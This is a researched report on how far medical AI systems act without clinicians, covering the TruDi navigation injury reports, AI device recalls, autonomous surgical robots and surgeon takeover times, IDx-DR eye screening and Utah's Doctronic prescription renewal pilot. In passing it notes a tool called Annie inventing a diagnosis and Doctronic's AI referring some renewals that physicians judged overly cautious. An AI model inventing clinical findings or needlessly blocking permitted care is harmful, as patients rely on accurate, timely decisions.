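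Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the AI and any injury. It said the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong.

Integra is right that the reports do not prove a link between the AI and the injuries. Reports rose from eight in about three years to 100 in about four, roughly a ninefold increase in the annual rate, but the counts don't show how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation may not have changed. They may also have started using it for harder operations, in which injuries are more common anyway. Reporting is incomplete too, and the share of incidents that people report can change, for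 instance when a lawsuit draws attention to a device. None of this shows that the AI was harmless, because ruling out a link would require the same missing data.

The way TruDi works is another reason for caution. Acclarent has said that the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the physician chooses, but most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments. That depends on registration, the alignment of the scan with the patient's head, which is difficult with or without AI. In UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), the surgeon Martin Citardi says the error should ideally be under 1 mm but in practice seems to exceed 1.5 mm, and that some surgeons report more than 3 mm.

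A bad alignment could therefore explain many of the reports without any fault in the AI. The new software could still have interfered with the tracking or made surgeons trust the display more. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need the software version and alignment error for every operation, including the ones that went well.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recall studies do show what share of authorised devices was recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, covered 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were linked to 182 recalls. According to MedTech Dive, the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of a function. Tinglong Dai, who led the study,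 said the vast majority of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial.

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters describes as about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Part of that difference may come from the age of the devices. The number of authorised AI devices has doubled since 2022, and a recall of a device authorised in 2023 had to be early for the study to count it. Recall counts also don't measure injuries, and a company that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than one that doesn't.

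A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, looked at 903 AI devices and found that recalls were more likely when information on supporting clinical studies was missing. This agrees with Dai's observation, though neither study can show that a trial would have prevented the recalls. Companies may run trials for different kinds of product from those they release without trials, and that could explain the difference in recalls.

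### The robots already in use

Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 (86%) at Level 1, where the surgeon keeps continuous control. Four (8%) were at Level 2, three (6%) at Level 3, and none at Level 4 or 5. One of the Level 2 robots, AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the surgeon has mapped which tissue to take out. The three Level 3 robots produce a plan for the individual patient and then help carry it out. One mills bone for joint replacements, one positions needles for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants.

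Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data in their submissions, including all three at Level 3 but just 13 of the 42 at Level 1. Most of the robots (44 of 49) reached the market by a route that mainly requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Lee and colleagues warn that a series of small changes, each compared only with the device before it, can produce a robot far more complex than the first.

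Gumbs and colleagues argue that Level 4 surgery is already routine. They place laser eye surgery, bone milling and the robotic delivery of radiation to brain tumours at Level 4 because a machine carries out the step that alters the tissue. In laser eye surgery, for example, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence.

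The disagreement is about which devices count as Level 4. In the scheme used by Lee and colleagues, a Level 4 robot selects the surgical plan. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon makes that selection by setting the parameters, so the procedure fits Level 2 better. Bone milling is closer to Level 4 because the software designs the plan. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) agree with Lee and colleagues and report no Level 4 device in clinical use.

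Lee and colleagues interpret the scale better, but Gumbs and colleagues have a point about supervision. Once the laser fires, the surgeon is on the loop whatever the robot's level of autonomy. This is acceptable partly because little is left to decide. The robot follows an existing plan, and the tissue can be expected to be where the scan or measurements located it.

### A gallbladder robot that corrects itself

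Soft organs are harder because they stretch and shift when an instrument touches them. An earlier robot, STAR, operated on the bowel of a live pig in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a rigid plan, according to The Robot Report. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes STAR's successor, a system from Johns Hopkins and its partners that used neither marked tissue nor a rigid plan. The new robot learned part of a gallbladder removal by imitating people. In this part, which has 17 steps, the robot closes two tubes with clips and cuts them.

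DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the two layers of SRT-H, each a separate AI model. Every three seconds, the upper layer, or planner, processes the five latest images from the camera inside the surgical field. It generates the next step in ordinary English, such as grabbing the gallbladder, and predicts whether the robot needs to correct itself. If so, it also generates a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The lower layer takes either the step or the correction, along with the camera images, and generates about two seconds of arm movement.

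According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot into a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed how to recover. Recovery matters because small failure rates add up over a long procedure. If a robot had a 97% chance of completing each of 17 steps and could not retry any, it would finish the sequence only about 60% of the time.

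The team then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps on every one, and people intervened only to load clips and change tools. According to ZME Science, it corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one case the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to one. The planner picked the right corrective instruction only 70% of the time, but it issued a new instruction every three seconds, so it had repeated chances to pick the right one.

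Eight successes out of eight is impressive for such a long sequence, but it leaves the failure rate very uncertain. A robot that fails one operation in five would still have about a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The corrections also matter, because a near miss that adds only a few seconds on a dead organ could be more serious in a patient. A robot can retry a missed grasp, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong duct.

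Axel Krieger, who leads the work, told Medical Design Briefs that the organs came from a butcher's shop. They did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood, but dye only changes how the tissue looks. Real bleeding can keep covering the place the robot needs to see.

Stitching robots have been tested under similarly forgiving conditions. *SutureBot* (2025) compared several AI models at sewing on practice pads. After a failed task, researchers reset the system by hand, which isn't possible in an operation.

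### Tests in living animals

Krieger said the next step for his own robot was testing on live animals. In September 2026, a team in Seoul reported a live-animal test of a different robot in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The team attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained an AI model on the recordings and used it to control two robot arms on four other rabbits.

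The robot removed the appendix in three of the four animals. In those three, it worked from the first approach to the final cut, made with an electrically heated instrument, without the surgeon touching the arm controls. In the fourth, the left arm was in an awkward position when the surgeon handed over control, and an automatic joint limit stopped the arm before the AI could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

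| | SRT-H | Appendix robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Pig organs outside the body | Live rabbits |
| Runs completed | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Who chose the next stage | The robot | The surgeon, by pressing a key |
| What people also did | Loaded clips, changed tools | Placed the instruments, could take over at any moment |

The rabbit test was more realistic but involved less autonomy. Yee and colleagues had built a program to recognise the stage of the operation from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time on the live rabbits because a change of camera had taken it outside its operating conditions. The consequences could have been serious. In simulation, 81% of runs safely reached and gripped the tissue with the correct stage, but only 25% did when they relied on a similar program to identify it.

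Simulations by Yee and colleagues also suggest that accuracy on recorded operations can be a poor guide to safety. As they retrained more of the model's image-processing layers, its predictions came slightly closer to what surgeons had done in the recordings, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A hospital or regulator that looked only at the first result would have chosen the more dangerous model. The live test was small, with one run per animal on a single day.

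Some other live tests involve less autonomy than their descriptions suggest. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that humanoid robots removed gallbladders from two live pigs, but a surgeon controlled them from a console throughout. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that acted by itself through complete operations in living subjects, but it controlled only the camera. Errors in aiming a camera don't cut tissue, and a surgeon can see them at once.

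Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies published up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) operating autonomously on a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies used explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed to meet regulators' requirements.

### How fast a surgeon can take over

The surgeon in the rabbit tests could take back control at any moment. How much protection this gives depends on how far an instrument moves before it stops:

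**distance travelled = speed × (time to notice and react + time for the robot to respond)**

The controller limited the instruments to 50 mm per second. Yee and colleagues measured a delay of 85 milliseconds before the arms began to respond to a command. If the arms took as long to respond to a stop command, an instrument at full speed would move about 4 mm after the surgeon gave the command.

Good measurements of how quickly surgeons take over from a robot are hard to find. Nagy and Haidegger call time the most crucial factor in a handover but say that researchers who automate surgical tasks rarely assess it. There is better data for driving. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that drivers take about 2.72 seconds on average to start taking control after a request. *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020) reports that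 a complete takeover takes between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when the situation isn't critical.

A surgeon who is already watching the instruments should react faster than a driver who has been looking elsewhere. The table uses an invented reaction time of half a second for such a surgeon and leaves out the robot's own delay.

| Instrument speed | Distance in 0.5 seconds (attentive surgeon, assumed) | Distance in 2.72 seconds (average driver) |
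|---|---|---|
| 1 mm per second | 0.5 mm | 2.7 mm |
| 10 mm per second | 5 mm | 27 mm |
| 50 mm per second | 25 mm | 136 mm |

Even 5 mm can be too far near an artery. An attentive surgeon can protect the patient only when the robot moves slowly, so a speed limit close to delicate tissue may help more than a surgeon with faster reactions. The calculation is pessimistic in that a surgeon can often see an instrument heading for the wrong place before it arrives. But some errors give less warning. The robot applied heat for only 3.0 to 4.6 seconds in each successful rabbit operation, so a supervisor who reacted as slowly as the average driver would have stepped in only after most of the burn was done.

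Stopping the robot may also not be enough. *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* describes experiments in which surgeons operated on pigs by remote control. In one task, they punctured a vein leading from the kidney and then had to stop the bleeding. They took an average of 8.9 seconds to compress the vein and, once they had picked up the needle, another 309 seconds to sew it shut. These surgeons already controlled the instruments and expected the bleeding, whereas a surgeon who unexpectedly took over from a robot would first have to work out what it had cut.

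*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares two ways of deciding when a robot should hand over to a human. If the human decides, they must watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next, which is a heavy burden. If the robot asks for help, the human can relax somewhat, but the robot has to detect its own problems early enough. In cars, such warnings can come too late. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety*, two vehicles that drifted out of their lanes warned the driver only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds beforehand, about a fifth of the average reaction time.

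Only automatic safeguards can act in time to stop the fastest errors. One example is the joint limit that stopped the arm in the fourth rabbit. Yee and colleagues also prevented the robot from applying heat unless five conditions held, including that the cutting jaw was closed and that the AI had requested heat twice in a row. Such rules are crude and wouldn't stop a robot from cleanly cutting the wrong structure, so there still needs to be a person who can see when it is about to do so.

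The person supervising a surgical robot may not always be a surgeon who could do the operation. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose putting partly autonomous robots in local hospitals to remove clots from stroke patients, who now often lose valuable time travelling to a specialist centre. A clinician would approve the plan for each part of the procedure, the robot would pause if it detected a fault, and local staff would learn how and when to intervene. The researchers would first automate the hardest part, which is steering through the blood vessels to the brain.

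This would make good use of a robot, but it weakens the fallback, because the local staff need the robot for the part they are least able to take over. A remote specialist could step in if the connection held, and the pig experiments are encouraging on that point. Researchers switched communication lines 175 times during 16 operations, and none of the faults the surgeons noticed coincided with a switch. The specialist would still have to be available and following closely enough to know where the catheter was when the robot stopped.

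## Eye screening that gives a diagnosis without a doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It was the first AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis on its own. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now calls it LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. IDx-DR ranks near the top of the autonomy scales because nobody rereads the images to check its diagnosis. However, it tests only for diabetic eye disease, and its result never leads directly to treatment.

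IDx-DR checks whether a person has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye. The disease is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults, and treatment works best early. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) note in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic test them during an ordinary visit.

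### From photograph to referral

The system is for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with retinopathy. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* also restricts it to one camera, the Topcon NW400. Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the centre of vision. The clinic's computer sends them to the company's server.

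One algorithm then checks whether the photographs show the right part of the retina and are sharp and well exposed. If they aren't, the operator retakes them. In the trial, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops after three failed attempts and could then try three more times. If the photographs are good enough, separate detectors look for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings into a single result for the patient.

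According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the system reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the doctor should refer the patient to an eye care professional, or that the result is negative and the patient should be screened again in 12 months. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, told Robeznieks in *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way* that a clinic can set up its records so that an abnormal result automatically generates a specialist appointment.

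When the system gives no result, the FDA tells clinics to retest or refer the patient immediately, according to the full text of its decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. If the photographs still fail after dilating drops, the patient should see an eye care provider, because a cataract or severe retinopathy may be the cause.

### The 2018 trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 American primary care practices in 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scans that show swelling in the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures without knowing the AI's answers. IDx, as the company was then called, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and kept the company away from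 it until the trial ended.

The AI gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people with an expert grading. The experts found more than mild disease in 198 of these 819 people, and the AI detected 173 of those cases. It gave a negative result to 556 of the other 621. The published sensitivity (the share of cases found) is 87.2%, and the specificity (the share of people without the disease who get a negative result) is 90.7%. The specificity was corrected because the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar partway through the trial to find enough cases.

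The sensitivity exceeded the 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75%. Still, Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified using the same grading scale.

Based on the photographs, 24 of the 25 people the AI missed had the mildest grade that counts as more than mild. It found everyone with a higher grade. It was less reliable with swelling at the centre of the macula, which can threaten sight and calls for prompt evaluation. It missed three of the 19 people whose scans showed such swelling.

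### What happens to 1,000 people

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of them (10%) have more than mild retinopathy, and the system performs as it did in the trial. It gives no result for 39 people, and the clinic refers them all. Of the 961 who get a result, about 96 have the disease, and the system detects 84 of them and misses 12. It also wrongly flags 80 of the other 865. Another 35 people without the disease are referred because they got no result, so about 115 people see a specialist needlessly.

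About 797 people get a negative result, and roughly one in 65 of them has the disease. If half of the 1,000 people would have had no eye examination without the system, about 50 of the 100 people with the disease would have gone unexamined.

The rows of the table vary first in prevalence (the share of people who have the disease) and then in the share of people who get a result. The third row uses the prevalence in the trial, and the last row uses the share who got a result in a German study.

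| Prevalence | People given a result | Cases missed if everyone without a result is referred | Cases missed if none of them are | False alarms | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% | 6 | 8 | 85 | 33% |
| 10% | 96.1% | 12 | 16 | 80 | 51% |
| 24.2% | 96.1% | 30 | 39 | 68 | 75% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 9 | 42 | 56 | 51% |

When the disease is rarer, the system misses fewer cases, but a larger share of its positive results are wrong. This happens even when specificity is high. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports that a different system in Liberia had a specificity of 99.7%, yet only 71.4% of its positive results were correct. Those figures imply that about 1% of the people tested had the disease.

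When poor photographs leave more people without a result, the system makes fewer decisions, so it misses fewer cases as long as the clinic refers all of those people. However, more than 350 people without the disease then see a specialist, about three times as many as before. If the clinic sends people without a result home instead, it misses 42 cases, 33 of them in people the AI never assessed.

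### Results from routine use

The German figures come from *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025), which tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a specialised diabetes hospital, without using eye drops. The system rejected the photographs of 25.5% of patients, and another 7.8% had no complete set of photographs. When it gave a result, its sensitivity was 90.2%, slightly higher than in the trial, and its specificity was 83.0%.

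Across all patients, however, the sensitivity was only 52.7%. This figure counts every case without a result as a miss, which is fair only if the hospital does nothing about those patients. If it refers them to specialists, the system misses 18 of 313 cases, or about 6%. Specialists would then examine 900 of the 1,716 patients, so the system would still avoid nearly half of the examinations.

The referral rule matters even more than the table suggests, because patients without a result were more likely to have more than mild retinopathy. The counts reported by Poschkamp and colleagues imply that about 23% of them had it, compared with 16% of those who got a result.

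Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, looked more closely at why photographs fail. They studied 875 patients at the same hospital during the first part of the same period, so this isn't independent evidence. Only 63.4% of patients got a result, and the rate was 32% among those with pupils narrower than 3 mm. Patients who got a result were 46 on average, while those whose photographs the system rejected were 61. With practice, a medical student's rejection rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

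The European version grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Compared with an ophthalmologist's examination, it overstated the severity in 41.0% of patients who received a result and understated it in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues regard overstatement as the safer error. This is right for a screening test, though overstatement sends more people to specialists. Some of the disagreement may be due to the ophthalmologists, because only one examined each patient, while the American trial used three expert readers.

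The trial's 96.1% could still be right despite these studies. The hospital used no drops, and Hunfeld and colleagues did not let operators retake photographs that the system rejected. In the trial, 23.6% of participants needed drops to get a result, so without drops the trial's failure rate would have been close to the German one. The German patients also included children and people already treated for retinopathy, who fall outside the FDA's conditions. The studies do show how much the system's usefulness depends on following the whole procedure, including steps that a busy clinic might skip.

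Better cameras may make the drops less necessary. AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports on a rival system used with a newer Topcon camera in an Israeli clinic. An operator with an hour of training got results for 245 of 256 patients without drops. This is a company's account of a small study with a single operator, but it suggests the German failure rate isn't inevitable.

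### Why the risk stays low

Nobody reviews the images before this system gives its answer, so the catch rate in the supervision formula is zero at that point. Its errors do relatively little damage because a specialist then examines everyone with a positive result. A false alarm takes up a patient's time and causes worry, but it doesn't lead to needless laser treatment. Almost all the remaining danger is to people with negative results, because no one examines them.

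A fixed question makes that danger measurable. The researchers could compare every answer with an expert's grading and count the errors, which would be much harder for a system that can write anything, such as Annie, the tool that invented a diagnosis of diabetes. The stated operating conditions ensure that the error rates apply to the patients and camera in use. When a photograph is too poor, the system gives no result and the patient goes to a human. A system can reject too many photographs, though. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, another system could not grade 20.9% of photographs for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for human graders.

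The narrow scope also limits what an intruder could do. Someone who took over the company's server could suppress referrals or flood specialists with false ones, but could not prescribe a drug. Because the server is central, one faulty update could produce the same errors in every clinic. The FDA required the company to define in advance which changes were large enough to need a new review. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows how the company tested one update against the original version. Sensitivity and specificity rose by about half a percentage point or less, while the share of people given a result fell from 96.35% to 95.18%.

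Digital Diagnostics also "assumes liability for the performance of the AI", according to Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava (2021) in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*. The American Medical Association recommends that developers of autonomous AI accept this liability and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*. This makes sense because a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't catch the AI's errors. It also gives the company a financial reason to have the system reject poor images and to keep it within its conditions of use.

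But this promise has limits. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, note that makers can negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or protection when the hospital's staff are at fault. A doctor who ignores a correct recommendation could still face a malpractice claim, and courts have not settled many of these questions. A clinic that never makes the recommended referral would probably have trouble blaming the software.

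### Objections

The system can miss other eye diseases that a specialist might notice. In the trial, the AI did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The FDA warns that patients should not rely on the system for any other disease and should still have their usual eye examinations. This warning only partly addresses the problem, because the system is most useful to people who skip those examinations. But a test for one disease is still better for them than no examination at all, which is often the realistic alternative.

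A negative result could also discourage someone from seeing a specialist. The FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch what an earlier one missed. This reasoning holds only if the disease becomes easier to detect as it worsens, because repeating the test straight away would usually give the same result. When 24 people took the test 10 times each, 23 of them got the same result every time. The trial supports the idea that worse disease is easier to detect, except in some cases of swelling.

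The patient also has to come back. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend specialist follow-up. This finding covers only people the screening had referred, not those it had reassured. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of AI screening measure diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients, so little is known about the harm from false reassurance.

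Performance can also change with the camera. In the study by Hunfeld and colleagues, operators using a Zeiss camera, which the FDA's authorisation doesn't cover, failed to get a full set of photographs from 40% of patients. The company tests new combinations of camera and software separately. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes its 2023 study of a version with a cheaper handheld camera at eight American primary care sites.

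Differences between populations are harder to rule out. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* reports that another system flagged one in three patients under 65 and one in two with type 1 diabetes, partly because young retinas reflect more light. IDx-DR's specificity was also lower in people under 65. The grading standard can also change the result. In a Dutch study summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% by one standard and 68% by another.

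Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy. But Black participants made up 28% of the 819 people in that analysis and 47% of the 73 they had to exclude. They describe the two groups as not significantly different in race, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The AI was not responsible for all of it, since 40 of the 73 lacked an expert grading.

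Much larger tests are possible. The New Indian Express' *Bengaluru med-tech firm's AI system demonstrates high accuracy* describes an evaluation of eight systems on more than 200,000 NHS screenings. The one made by the Indian company Remidio had 87% sensitivity, consistent across age, sex and ethnicity. Testing LumineticsCore on that many screenings would answer the objection far better than the 198 cases in its original trial.

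## AI prescription renewals in Utah

IDx-DR had to pass a trial before the FDA let it diagnose anyone on its own. Utah is instead starting a system under full supervision and giving it more autonomy as evidence about it accumulates. In January 2026 the state announced that AI from Doctronic, a New York company, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. For now, a doctor has to approve each renewal. If the results are good enough, the AI will later send renewals straight to the pharmacy.

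Utah normally reserves decisions about prescription renewals for licensed clinicians. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for one company to test whether they need changing. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), no other state had approved a program in which AI legally takes part in renewal decisions. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

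### From request to pharmacy

Doctronic and Utah signed their agreement in October 2025. The published version, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists 192 drugs, including statins, inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list excludes injectables and ADHD medications, and that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal.

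A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match, then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. Next, the AI asks what the drug is for, how well it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about blood tests and checks the patient's other medicines for interactions. Finally, it applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

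The AI must refer the case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, if information conflicts, if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing harm. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI renewal back to one. But when the software can't match the patient to the label, it offers an email address for technical support, which is little help to someone about to run out of heart medication.

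The system's biggest gap is that it lacks the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what a patient collected from the pharmacy, but not whether their kidneys are failing or a hospital decided to stop the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office acknowledges that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It nevertheless recommends against requiring patients to either share their record or attend a telehealth appointment. Such a rule could shut out many of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. The office wants Doctronic to encourage patients to do one or the other and to record why some decline.

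### When a doctor checks

The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The state has also tightened the first threshold. Each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

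A human is in the loop only in phase one. From phase two, patients may already be taking a drug when a doctor first looks at the case, and a monthly review could come after someone has finished a 30-day supply. The doctors' catch rate in the supervision formula therefore falls to zero. A pharmacist could still stop some errors, because Doctronic must label renewals that come from the AI.

A late review is more useful for prescription renewals than for surgery, because a drug that no longer suits a patient often does its damage over weeks or months. A doctor who notices the mistake can phone the patient and tell them to stop taking the drug. But a patient on a blood thinner who has started to bleed can't wait for a monthly review.

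The pilot was still in phase one in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026). No patient should therefore have received a drug on the AI's decision alone so far, although early headlines suggested otherwise. The original agreement ran until that month, and the office says any extension requires a decision.

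### The first five months

Before the pilot, the main evidence for Doctronic's AI was a study that the company's founders co-wrote. Across 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, so the study was a poor test of whether the AI can judge if a patient should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

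The state published results from the pilot in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The figures work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests.

| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
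| First physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, second found the renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | 2 |
| **AI referred the case to a physician** | **28** |
| Physician found the referral appropriate | 19 |
| Physician found the referral overly cautious | 9 |

Neither outlet gives the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number can't be inferred from the original 250-patient threshold either, because the state changed the threshold during the pilot. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would be 89% to 93%.

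MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* points out that the physicians who did the reviewing are employees of Doctronic, which needs good results to reach the next phase.

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable commentary, cites a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts a recommendation as appropriate if either the first or the second physician accepted it. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the cases the first approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

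The 91% figure may, however, make the AI look worse than it is. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. No system can agree with every doctor when the doctors themselves differ over whether a patient needs another blood test. Most of the disagreements also seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated the cases from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the office's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state.

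A more basic problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A reviewer can't easily notice a symptom the AI never asked about, just as no one could have known from Annie's summary alone that the patient had tonsillitis. Automation bias could also make reviewers too ready to accept the AI's decisions, and the agreement doesn't require Doctronic to test for this with planted errors.

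The state has started an independent review to check the company's reported data but appears not to have published any results yet. Until it does, the five-month figures are best read as the company's account of its own product. They suggest that the AI is cautious and usually reasonable, but they provide little evidence about rare, serious mistakes.

Utah has also set a stricter standard for Legion Health, which runs a second renewal pilot. Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in its first phase and more than 99% in its second, according to the office's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Doctronic's agreement with the state made physician agreement a benchmark but set no number. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of Legion's first-phase requirement if the state measured both companies the same way.

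### What 250 cases can prove

Suppose that Doctronic's doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. That would sound reassuring, but it would leave room for a fairly high error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. When p is small, the answer is close to 3 divided by n, so statisticians call it the rule of three:

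**highest compatible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases with no errors**

For 250 cases, this is 1.2%, or about one patient in 83. The last column of the table shows what the highest compatible rate would mean if the AI then renewed 100,000 prescriptions.

| Cases reviewed, no serious errors found | Highest compatible rate | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
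| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate could be far lower, or even zero. But a mediocre system could also get through 250 cases without a serious error by luck. A system that makes such errors in 0.5% of cases has about a 29% chance of doing so.

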